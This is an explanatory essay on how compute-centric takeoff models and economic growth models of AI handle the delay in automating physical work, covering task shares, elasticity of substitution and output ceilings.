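# How economic and takeoff models of AI represent the lag in physical automation

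## Background: the models and the places where physical work can enter them

Economists and AI forecasters build mathematical models to estimate how fast advanced AI could develop and how it would affect economic growth. These models usually divide the economy's work into tasks, specify when AI becomes able to do each one, and calculate research progress or output from the tasks that people and machines complete. Many of these tasks are physical, such as laying bricks, loading vans and wiring data centres. Software alone can't do them, and the machines that might do them must first be designed and then manufactured in large numbers. The physical lag is the delay between the automation of thinking and the automation of this physical work.

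Compute-centric takeoff models forecast AI progress itself. The best-known is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson described in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its inputs are the computation needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, the smaller amount needed for an AI that can do a fifth of that work, the growth of spending on chips and research, and the progress that research produces. It projects algorithms, chips, training runs and GDP year by year. These projections are used to calculate how long AI takes to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, which is about three years in the median simulation.

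Integrated growth models put AI inside a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, presented one in *GATE* (2025). In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to make households as well off as possible over time. Davidson's model instead sets the growth of AI investment by rules of thumb. GATE's users choose the inputs, including the computation needed for full automation and the cost of expanding the capital stock quickly. The model then projects world output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks that AI performs over time. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls these projections conditional forecasts and trusts their general shape more than their numbers.

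Analyses of explosive growth examine whether AI could raise the growth of world output to about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. They use standard growth models, assume that AI can replace labour, work out the effect on growth, and then weigh the objections. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put the chance of such growth this century above 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth were about even. They count growth as explosive only if output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson notes that the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% annual growth and every two or three years at 30%.

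### The parts these models share

A task is a unit of work, usually smaller than a job. Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy counts as a cognitive task any part of the work that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, which includes much more than office work. When a plumber fixes a leaking pipe, looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding each movement of the hands are all cognitive. The physical task is moving the wrench, which needs a body or a machine.

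Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so doubling both quadruples it. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations, and the numbers are so large that modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The full-automation requirement, T, is the effective training compute at which AI could do every task included in the model. The FLOP gap is the number of OOMs between AI that starts to automate a notable share of those tasks and AI that can do them all. Takeoff speed is the time it takes to get from a notable share, 20% in Davidson's report, to all of them. In his simplest estimate, crossing a gap of four OOMs at half an OOM a year takes eight years. His full model also includes AI's contribution to its own development.

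The tasks then have to add up to output. A removal firm needs planning and carrying, and a brilliant route plan shifts no sofas. Economists represent this with a CES function, which combines inputs with one constant elasticity of substitution. For a firm whose two tasks count equally it is

Y = (½P^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Y is output, P is planning, C is carrying and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. Suppose, as an illustration, that software multiplies the planning by a hundred while the carrying stays as it was. At σ = 2, output rises about thirtyfold. At σ = 1 (the limiting case of the formula) it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it does not quite double, and no further amount of planning would take it past double.

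Much therefore depends on whether σ is below 1. *GATE* allows only values below 1 between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but that range is for substitution between capital and labour, not between thinking and handling.

Labour reallocation, the movement of workers from automated tasks to those not yet automated, raises the limit. If the firm has as many planners as carriers and the planners start carrying boxes, the firm can carry twice as many boxes and its maximum output doubles. GATE lets users choose either instant reallocation or none, and the reality lies between the two. In Davidson's takeoff model, workers move instantly.

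An accumulable factor is an input that investment can increase, such as machines or chips. A farmer who spends the proceeds of a good harvest on a new tractor adds to the country's stock of machines. Land is not accumulable, because buying his neighbour's field would not give the country any more of it. The human workforce is not accumulable nowadays either, since people in richer countries have not responded to higher incomes by having more children.

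Technology grows by research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research effort produces technical progress and each further advance takes more effort, much as an apple picker fills the first basket from the low branches and needs a ladder for the next. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ,

where A is productivity and I is investment in research. A larger φ means that the remaining apples get out of reach sooner; a λ below 1 means that extra researchers partly get in each other's way. The ratio λ/φ gives the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort eventually buys. For the productivity of the American economy they take a value of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. For the performance of computer chips per dollar, Davidson's estimate is about five, which goes a long way towards explaining why takeoff models move so much faster than ordinary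 growth models.

### Why labour that can accumulate could speed up growth

Davidson explains that investment in machines alone cannot keep raising growth, because with the number of workers fixed, each new machine adds less than the last. For example, handing out more laptops helps people get more done at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use another one.

If investment can buy workers too, its returns stop falling. A second factory with a second staff of AI systems produces as much as the first, so doubling capital and labour doubles output. Both factories can use the same design without either having less of it, so doubling technology as well more than doubles output. The extra output then pays for more machines, workers and technology, and the growth rate rises.

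Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A · K^β, where K is all capital, including the machines that now do the work of labour. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to exceed only 0.68, and it would be 1 if factories could be copied perfectly. Growth can therefore accelerate even if land or other fixed inputs lower β by a fair amount. A weaker form of the argument holds with technology frozen. In a second model, investment adds AI workers and capital at constant returns, and growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the computing cost of such a worker at about $15,000, so the condition holds at an ordinary saving rate of 20%.

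History offers some support. On Davidson's account, before about 1880 more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up over the centuries. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop, and growth in income per head at the economic frontier settled at about 2% a year. AI that replaced workers would restore the loop. The account is uncertain because the ancient data are poor, and Davidson concedes that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the industrial revolution.

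In his thought experiment for the AI case, a company announces robots that can do anything a human labourer can do, for less money. This makes the logic clear, but it assumes that capable robots arrive at the same time as capable AI, which is the point in doubt here.

### Capability and output are separate outcomes

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves, from impact takeoff speed, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. Davidson's headline results concern capabilities. His milestone is AI that could "readily" automate all cognitive tasks, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. The milestone also requires enough computing power to run all the copies, but it does not require anyone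 to have deployed them.

He expects impact to come more slowly, because people will be cautious and deployment takes time, though competition could shorten the delays in some fields. But he thinks AI well above human level might remove the delays, and much of the impact could then arrive at once. The takeoff report for Open Philanthropy says that AI able to overpower humanity could exist before AI has added $10 trillion a year to world output.

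The $10 trillion figure shows how easily the physical part of work is overlooked. World output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to labour, so a fifth of the work comes to $10 trillion. Davidson says in a footnote that this is a little high because many tasks are partly physical (he adds that AI would also produce more at its tasks than the people it replaces). A lag in physical automation lowers output directly, but it slows the growth of AI capabilities only where developing AI depends on physical work, such as building chip factories and running laboratory experiments.

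### Where a physical lag can enter

A modeller can represent the lag in five places: the list of tasks, the compute each task needs, robot technology, the number of robots, and the experiments that research depends on.

Modellers choose which tasks to include before they calculate anything. If they include only cognitive tasks, a model can reach 100% automation while people still do all the plumbing, and physical work must be represented elsewhere in the model or left out. Davidson's model represents part of it by assigning a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. GATE includes all labour tasks, so a forecast of full automation covers physical labour in GATE but only cognitive labour in Davidson's model.

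Once physical tasks are on the list, the modeller can place them further up the scale of compute, so that AI learns to fold laundry several OOMs after it learns to draft contracts. The lag then lasts as long as the extra compute takes to arrive. GATE has such a scale, but Epoch AI does not specify which tasks sit at its difficult end, and *GATE* lists the missing distinction between manual and cognitive tasks among its limitations. Nor does the default for T contain a visible allowance for bodies. It is 10^36.5 FLOP for all tasks, based on an earlier estimate that drew on the human brain and evolution, against Davidson's best guess of 10^36 for cognitive tasks alone. (The two figures use algorithms of different years as their base, so the comparison is loose.)

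The bottleneck may be robot hardware rather than compute. Robots need hands, sensors and motors that are good enough and cheap enough, and these come from engineering research. A model could add a fixed number of years for that research, or let automated researchers shorten it. Neither of the two large models, GATE and Davidson's, has a variable for this research. GATE holds productivity outside AI constant, and Davidson does not model the automation of research in general.

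The robots then have to be built. A trained AI can run on any suitable chip that is available, but each robot has to be made in a factory. The natural measure of the speed of production is the robot doubling time, which is how long an economy needs to double its stock of working robots. For example, an economy that starts with a million robots and doubles them every year has about a billion after ten years. If it doubles them every three months, it reaches a billion in about two and a half years.

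Robots would add cost as well as delay. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their figure of $15,000 for an AI worker leaves out robotics, and mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every AI worker needed one such robot, again as an illustration, their condition for 30% growth would require a saving rate of about 83% instead of 20%. This shows how much the result depends on treating the new workers as software, though it is too harsh as a forecast, since many workers would need no body and, as they point out, prices could fall a long way as production expands.

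The last place physical work can enter the models is in experiments, where a lag can hold back capabilities as well as output. A new chip process has to run on real equipment, and a new material has to sit in a real furnace, no matter how many automated researchers there are. Davidson names physical experiments among the bottlenecks that could keep growth below 30%, and in the takeoff report he allows that they could slow the improvement of AI hardware even after AI can do all the thinking.

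## How much of the economy's work is physical

A lag in physical automation matters more when physical work makes up more of the economy. Estimates for the United States run from about a third of working hours to nearly two thirds of jobs. They differ mainly because researchers define physical work differently, and because some measure jobs while others measure hours or pay.

Most researchers start from O\*NET, a database of American occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It contains workers' survey answers about their jobs (such as how often they work outdoors or how much they handle objects) and a list of tasks for each occupation. The current version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). To get a figure for the whole economy, researchers combine these descriptions with official data on how many people work in each occupation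 and what they earn.

### Counting whole jobs

The simplest method sorts whole occupations into those people can do from home and those they can't. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, did this to find out how much of the economy could carry on under social distancing. They counted an occupation as work that people could do entirely from home unless it met any of fifteen conditions based on two O\*NET surveys. For instance, they ruled out an occupation if most of its workers were outdoors every day, if they spent most of their time walking or running, or if they rated handling objects as very important.

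An estimated 37% of US jobs can be done from home, including all computer jobs. The other 63%, including all construction jobs, must be done on site. On-site jobs account for 54% of wages and jobs that can be done from home account for 46%, which implies that jobs that can be done from home pay about 45% more on average.

The economists checked their method by rating the occupations themselves. They agreed with each other in about 85% of cases and found slightly fewer remote jobs. They also call 37% an upper bound on the share of jobs that can be done from home, because their conditions cover only features that clearly prevent it. So the true share of on-site jobs is probably higher than 63%. But the share of work that is physical is probably a good deal lower, because meeting one condition classifies a whole job as on-site, including its paperwork.

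Weighting by output gives a smaller number, since part of output goes to the owners of capital. If labour receives about half of output, Davidson's figure for the world, on-site jobs with 54% of wages would account for roughly 27% of output. This share measures what employers pay for the work, and output could fall by far more if nobody did it. A supermarket spends a small part of its takings on stacking shelves, but it would sell very little if the shelves were empty.

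### Counting tasks and hours

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a McKinsey report, classifies the activities within jobs instead of whole jobs. It divides American working hours by the abilities each activity needs. Activities that need physical abilities take up 35% of hours, and the other 65% are nonphysical. The time a builder spends on invoices therefore counts as nonphysical, even though the builder's job is not remote. About 40% of workers spend more than half of their working day on physical activities.

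Yee and colleagues then estimate that existing technology, including technology that has worked only in a laboratory, could in theory automate 57% of these hours, with software agents doing 44% and robots 13%. Agents could therefore take over about two thirds of the nonphysical hours, and robots a little over a third of the physical ones. Much of this physical work is in jobs such as driving and operating machines, which they think could in theory be almost completely automated. These figures come from the slower of two expert scenarios, and the faster one gives a total of 65%. They stress that adoption may take decades.

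Studies of exposure to language models are less useful for measuring how much work is physical, although people often cite them for that. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counts tasks that a language model could help a worker finish in half the time or less, and finds that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. In Anthropic's breakdown of these results by type of job, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office work, but not physical farm work.

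Some of the remaining tasks are not physical. A language model can fail at a task because the task requires tact, or because the law reserves it for someone with a licence. In the McKinsey report, about a third of nonphysical hours draw on social and emotional skills that AI mostly lacks.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, try to separate these reasons. They had language models score each task on three scales: how much judgement it takes, how much contact with the physical world it needs, and how far laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. They also split up tasks that mix thinking with manual work. For example, O\*NET lists "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but the diagnosis is difficult and digital while the repair is simpler and manual. This turned the 18,796 tasks into 23,850.

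By one estimate, 40.2% of American labour time, weighted by its place in the economy, goes to work that is purely digital, within the reach of current AI and free of serious regulatory barriers. The full digital share must be larger, because this figure leaves out digital work that needs an expert or a licence. So at most about 60% of labour time is physical, even when "physical" includes walking around and looking at things.

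*Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI at work, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label whether each O\*NET task requires touching or moving objects or people, not counting typing and using a mouse. Two people also labelled 200 tasks by hand. One agreed with the model on 183 and the other on 184, and they agreed with each other on 181. So labelling is fairly consistent when everyone uses the same definition, and the model is about as good at it as a person. But the labels are based on short written descriptions, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* warns that a task that looks suitable for AI from its description may depend on physical access in practice. Checking a maintenance record, for example, requires physical access if the record is in a folder in the boiler room.

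In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) rank 774 occupations by how closely their work matches what robots might one day do. They had a language model rate how strongly 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, relate to 52 human abilities, then weighted the ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability. Construction is the group of jobs most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models, and computing is the reverse. Across 22 groups of jobs, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93.

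Some of that correlation comes from the method. Both rankings use the same list of abilities, and an occupation that relies more on its workers' hands will tend to rely less on their writing. But Sartor and colleagues also compare the rankings with evidence from workers who judged the output of language models on real tasks. The models could do an acceptable job on about 12% of tasks in construction and 52% in computing, and the order of the groups in between was close to the language-model ranking. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which builds its index on a different theory, also ranks maintenance, farming and construction as least exposed to AI. The order therefore looks reliable. Sartor and colleagues caution that their scores give only an order, so the scores can't be used to work out what percentage of work is physical.

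### One nurse, three definitions

How much work counts as physical depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a nurse spends four hours of a ten-hour shift writing notes, phoning doctors and planning medication, and the other six giving injections, dressing wounds and helping patients out of bed.

If we classify each job as either physical or not, all ten hours of a nurse's work count as physical, because she can't nurse from home. In Dingel and Neiman's data, only 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs could be done remotely.

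If only the manual tasks count as physical, the figure drops to six hours. The McKinsey report counts roughly this way, and it still puts registered nurses in a group of occupations that would remain mostly human. In that group, about half of all hours go to physical work that current technology can't do.

Under the narrowest definition, which follows Davidson's idea of a cognitive task, only the movement itself counts as physical, so even the six hours are only partly physical. While the nurse dresses a wound, she also looks for signs of infection, judges how tight the bandage should be and decides where to put her fingers next.

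A nurse looks and moves at the same time, so a stopwatch can't separate the two. One way to value the movement is to ask what a hospital would pay for a mechanical body that she could steer from home. If it would pay a third of her wage for the six hours of a ten-hour shift that involve movement, the physical part of her shift would be worth two hours out of the ten.

The same change of definition shrinks the physical share of the whole economy from 63%, counting on-site jobs, to 35%, counting hours of physical activity. None of these studies estimates the share for movement alone. For illustration, if seeing and deciding made up half the value of physical hours, movement's share would be about 18%, and if they made up three quarters, it would be about 9%. A forecast that AI will soon do "all cognitive work" could therefore mean a little over a third of jobs or about nine tenths of the value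 of all work, depending on the definition used.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* offers some dated evidence on how well machines can do the physical and cognitive parts of a nurse's job. In 2022, twelve computer scientists judged whether AI and robots could do 13 tasks from vocational exams, including one for nurses. They generally rated machines lower on physical subtasks than on reasoning and language. On the nursing task, both robotics specialists and other experts doubted that machines could manage the physical part, and they also thought that talking to patients would be hard for AI. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and in follow-up meetings the experts said it had improved on earlier systems in both language and reasoning, so the cognitive half of the assessment was quickly out of date.

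### Being there and being good with your hands

Some jobs require workers to be present in person but don't require much manual dexterity. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives teachers and pharmacists as examples. He contrasts them with car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, who need dexterity and whose jobs he expects to take longer to automate. He calls his argument speculative, but the distinction doesn't depend on his predictions being right.

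Data on remote work don't separate physical work from work that has to be done on site. Dingel and Neiman count 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which made sense in 2020 when many schools were teaching online. If they had counted teachers as on-site workers, the share of jobs that can be done remotely would have fallen by about six percentage points, to 31%, with no change in the amount of manual work. A further 14% of employment is in occupations that failed only one of the conditions for remote work, most often because the work involves dealing directly with the public. Some of these jobs may depend more on dealing with people in person than on dexterity.

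Some odd results in the ranking by Sartor and colleagues illustrate the same point. Door-to-door salespeople are among the twenty occupations least exposed to robots, although they spend the day walking from house to house. Airline pilots are among the twenty most exposed, but replacing one might not require a robot with hands, because software could operate the motors that already move an aeroplane's controls. Replacing a plumber would require building a machine as well as software.

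The length of the lag depends on the kind of physical work a job involves. If a job only requires someone to be present, a screen or a simple machine on wheels might be enough. Jobs for which a suitable machine already exists might need only better software. The lag should be longest for skilled handling in places that keep changing, such as a flooded bathroom or a hospital ward.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's physical scale has four levels above purely digital work. In a hospital, watching a patient walk down the corridor would be at the lowest of the four, since it involves perception but no handling. Loading instruments into a tray at a fixed bench would be at the second level, and dressing a wound would be at the third, because every patient is different. Catching someone who faints would be at the highest level, which their test defines as work where a five-second pause would cause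 failure. A modeller could use such a scale to give each kind of physical work its own automation delay.

### Why the share is larger in poorer countries

Most of these figures describe the United States, but the models often forecast world output. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, using International Labour Organization data on how many people do each kind of work. In Mexico and Turkey, people could do fewer than 25% of jobs from home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. In countries where income per head is less than a third of the American level, the share of jobs that could be done from home may be only half as large as in the United States.

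The main reason is that more people in poorer countries farm, build and sell things in person, and fewer work in banks or universities. Even in the United States, people could do only 8% of agricultural jobs from home, compared with 76% of jobs in finance and insurance.

The method probably understates the difference, because it assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. It treats an American farmer, who may split the day between a tractor and a spreadsheet, the same as a farmer who works two acres with a hoe. Dingel and Neiman note that the work within an occupation likely varies with a country's income, but they don't try to correct for it.

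Research on language models shows a similar pattern. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report an estimate by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) that 0.4% of employment in low-income countries faces automation, compared with 5.5% in high-income countries. Some of that gap reflects poor access to computers and the internet, not differences in the amount of physical work.

A model of the world economy that uses the American share of physical work will therefore understate the share of workers who do physical work. It will understate physical work's share of pay and output by less, because rich countries account for so much of both.

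### What would happen to the share if thinking became cheap

All these estimates use today's wages, which AI would change. Suppose a house extension costs £10,000 for drawings and calculations and £30,000 for building work. If software cuts the cost of the drawings and calculations to £100, building work goes from 75% of the bill to more than 99%, even though the builders charge the same. If the lower total price also leads more people to want extensions, the builders can raise their prices.

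The CES function from the background section gives the general rule. Let R be total pay for physical tasks divided by total pay for cognitive tasks. If the amount of cognitive work rises by a factor of m while the amount of physical work stays the same, then

new R = old R × m^((1 − σ)/σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is below 1, the exponent is positive and physical work takes a growing share. The price of cognitive work falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend less on it in total.

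This illustration assumes that physical tasks start at 35% of pay, a figure taken from McKinsey's estimate of their share of hours, and that AI multiplies cognitive work by ten. The physical share of pay then rises to about 84% if σ = 0.5 and 49% if σ = 0.8, and stays at 35% if σ = 1. If σ were 2, cognitive work could easily replace physical work, and the physical share would fall to about 15%.

The effect would be smaller if workers moved into physical jobs. If enough moved to double the amount of physical work, the physical share at σ = 0.5 would be 73% instead of 84%. Capable robots would reduce the effect further by making physical work cheap as well. But as long as robots lag behind, the physical share could become large even if it is small today.

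*GATE* can't show the pay for physical work rising in this way, because it has no wages or prices and does not separate manual tasks from cognitive ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that this distinction is likely to be important, because AI has so far made slower progress in the physical world. It left the distinction out because including it would take a lot of computation and would be "highly speculative", since there were no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of the parameters that describe how robots produce things.

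The task labels from 2025 and 2026 fill some of this gap by showing which tasks need a body and roughly how much time people spend on them. They don't show how much of a task's value comes from movement rather than from perception and decisions, or how easily cheap AI cognitive work could substitute for scarce physical work. A modeller could still add a physical category to *GATE*, vary its share of tasks from about 10% to 60%, and see how much the forecast changes.

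## How unautomated physical work limits output

If AI made cognitive work almost free while people still did all the physical work, output would rise for a while and then level off. For example, at σ = 0.5 and with the same number of carriers, no amount of planning could more than double the output of the removal firm in the background section. A whole economy has a similar ceiling, which depends on the share of tasks people still do, how easily other work can make up for those tasks, and whether displaced workers move into them.

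### Deriving the ceiling

Imagine an economy in which all tasks matter equally and each has the same number of workers. Call the amount of work they do on each task 1. AI then takes over some of the tasks and does m times as much of each, while people carry on with the rest, which make up a share s of all tasks. The CES function combines everything into one total, the labour composite:

L = (s · 1^ρ + (1 − s) · m^ρ)^(1/ρ).

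Before automation, m is 1 and so is L. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks as m grows. If AI work becomes unlimited, the second term disappears and leaves

L = s^(1/ρ).

This is the ceiling if the displaced workers simply stop working. If they all move to the remaining tasks, as the removal firm's planners did, the same workforce has fewer tasks to cover, and each task gets 1/s times as many workers. The ceiling rises by the same factor:

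L = s^(1/ρ − 1).

With s = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. The labour composite can then rise to about 1.7 times its starting level if no workers move from automated to unautomated tasks, and to about 2.8 times if all of them do. These two cases match GATE's two settings for labour reallocation. The table gives illustrative ceilings for other values.

| Share of tasks people still do (s) | σ | Ceiling if no workers move | Ceiling if all workers move |
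|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 39 | 98 |

σ can matter more than the share. If nobody moves and σ is 0.5, cutting the human share from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the ceiling from 1.7 to 2.5. Leaving the share at 0.6 and raising σ to 0.8 lifts the ceiling to 7.7. This is awkward for forecasters, because they know much less about σ than about how much work is physical.

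The higher ceilings also take much more AI work to reach. If people still do 40% of tasks and nobody switches tasks, ten times as much AI work brings the labour composite to 2.2 at σ = 0.5, close to the ceiling of 2.5. At σ = 0.8, the same increase brings it only to 3.4, and a million times as much AI work brings it to 32, still short of the ceiling of 39. So if σ is fairly high, a shortage of chips or electricity may limit output long before physical work does.

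Output also depends on buildings and equipment. Suppose labour receives two thirds of income and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1. If the labour composite rises to 2.5 times its old level while capital stays the same, output rises to only about 1.8 times its old level. It reaches 2.5 times once the capital stock has grown in proportion, but putting up the new buildings is largely physical work.

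### Growth below a ceiling that can rise

A ceiling limits the level of output, but growth can be very fast until output reaches it. An economy that grows to 6.25 times its original size in ten years grows by about 20% a year. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would reach that size in seven years. Predictions of several years of explosive growth are therefore compatible with predictions that physical work will eventually stop it.

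The ceiling also rises as robots take over physical tasks. If displaced workers can move freely, the ceiling is proportional to s^(−1/(1 − σ)), where s is the share of tasks that people do, so at σ = 0.5 halving that share quadruples the ceiling. Once cognitive work is abundant, growth depends on how quickly the share falls. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, robots would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year at σ = 0.5, or about 5% at σ = 0.8. These figures are illustrative and assume that investment in buildings and equipment keeps up.

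Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this mechanism with Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones expand. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' wages have risen along with everyone else's, so haircuts have become expensive compared with factory-made shirts. Growth may therefore depend on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

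In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and σ is below 1. Automation concentrates a fixed workforce on fewer tasks, which multiplies labour's contribution by the factor in the second formula above. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, enough to raise this multiplier by 2% a year, and growth settles at a steady rate. The share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, yet workers still receive about two thirds of income because the few tasks they still do are essential and scarce.

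In another simulation, the technology also improves by 2% a year, and automation goes just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then speeds up for 150 years, until automation stops, so growth can accelerate even when automation is incomplete. But when σ is below 1, growth in this model can explode only if machines take over every task, while at σ = 1 it can explode if they take over a large enough fraction. If robots could never do some physical jobs, σ would therefore determine whether growth could keep accelerating without limit.

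### Weak links and past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify how much unautomated tasks limit output. They call tasks weak links because, when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1, the scarcest task holds back all the others. They set σ at 0.3, so more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

In one calculation, AI does all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, and cognitive workers are assumed to earn half of labour income, or about a third of GDP, beforehand. By the formula s^(1/ρ), where s is the remaining two thirds of GDP, GDP would rise by only about 18%. With a higher elasticity of substitution (σ), the gain would be larger. GDP would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

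The 18% depends heavily on the displaced workers not taking up other work. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and investors gave them as much equipment as the people already there, those tasks would have twice the workers and twice the equipment, and GDP would rise to nearly 2.4 times its old level. That is too optimistic for the first few years, because the displaced workers would at first be less skilled at these tasks than the people already doing them.

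Jones and Tonetti then use history to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each one was automated at different dates. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, that pace raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% growth in labour's effectiveness that they find in the official data. On this account, people have hardly got better at the tasks they still do, and growth has come from giving more tasks to machines that keep improving.

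This evidence is shaky. Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates a "heroic" measurement, and in a January 2026 draft they described them as the key weak link in their results. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

For the future, the model adds a feedback loop in which research improves machines, machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and research speeds up. The model is run at two speeds. In one, machines improve across the economy as they have in the past, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% higher than it would be at constant growth, down from 19% in the January draft.

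In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and goes to infinity before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a revised version with growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and so puts growth at 30% or more by then.

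None of these simulations distinguishes cognitive tasks from physical ones. Machines take over tasks from a single list, and the last tasks on it limit output. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for someone with dementia through a confused night. In a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. If the physical weak links take longer to automate than tasks have historically taken, even the slower version could be too fast.

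### Automating remote work alone

Matthew Barnett's essay *Consequences of automating remote work* (Epoch AI, 2025) considers the case in which software can do everything people can do from home and robots make no progress. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. The model labeled about 34% of tasks as remote.

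Barnett's estimate looks close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but their figure is for whole jobs. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations. He suggests the difference is due to standards, because during the pandemic people accepted remote versions of services they would normally have wanted in person.

He then puts remote and on-site work into a CES function and multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, which would mean tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that running ten billion of them would take the equivalent of about 250 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips), which he thinks could be possible in the early 2030s. He also assumes that about half the people who lose remote work move to on-site tasks.

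American GDP doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. Spread over a decade, those increases mean annual growth of over 7% and over 25%, respectively. Barnett thinks a tenfold rise is probable and doesn't rule out a hundredfold one.

The ceiling formula explains the lower result. If people still do 66% of tasks and half of the displaced workers move into those tasks, output can rise to at most about 1.9 times its old level. Output in the pessimistic scenario is already close to that ceiling, so billions more digital workers would barely increase it.

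At σ = 10, output has no ceiling, because enough remote work can replace any amount of physical work. If every on-site worker in the country stopped working, the formula would still give about 30% of normal output, and more remote workers could make up the rest. In reality, nobody would be harvesting food or repairing power lines, so σ = 10 can't be right for extreme changes, even if it fits small ones.

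### The evidence on σ

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ comes from Covid. Roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, and GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that GDP should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes, especially since millions of people stopped working altogether. When he fits the CES function to data from this period, he gets σ = 12.9, which he says readers should take "with a huge grain of salt".

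Barnett acknowledges another explanation in his Epoch AI essay, which is that many of the tasks people took home may have been suitable for remote work all along. An accountant who starts working from home hasn't replaced physical work with remote work, because she does the same work in a different place. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) reports that most Americans were pleasantly surprised by how productive they could be at home and gives this as one reason so many still work there, which fits the second explanation better than the first.

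Barnett replies that the choice between these explanations doesn't affect his conclusion. If σ isn't high, the remote share of work must be, so automating that work would still have a very large effect. His argument holds for a doubling of GDP but not for a tenfold increase. If 60% of tasks are remote and σ is 0.5, output levels off at 2.5 to 6.25 times its original level, depending on how many remote workers move to physical work. A larger remote share would raise this limit, but output stays limited unless σ is at least 1.

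The pandemic was also a poor test of how much output depends on physical work, because much of the essential physical work continued in hospitals, warehouses and food shops. And as Barnett notes, GDP may not have reflected a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

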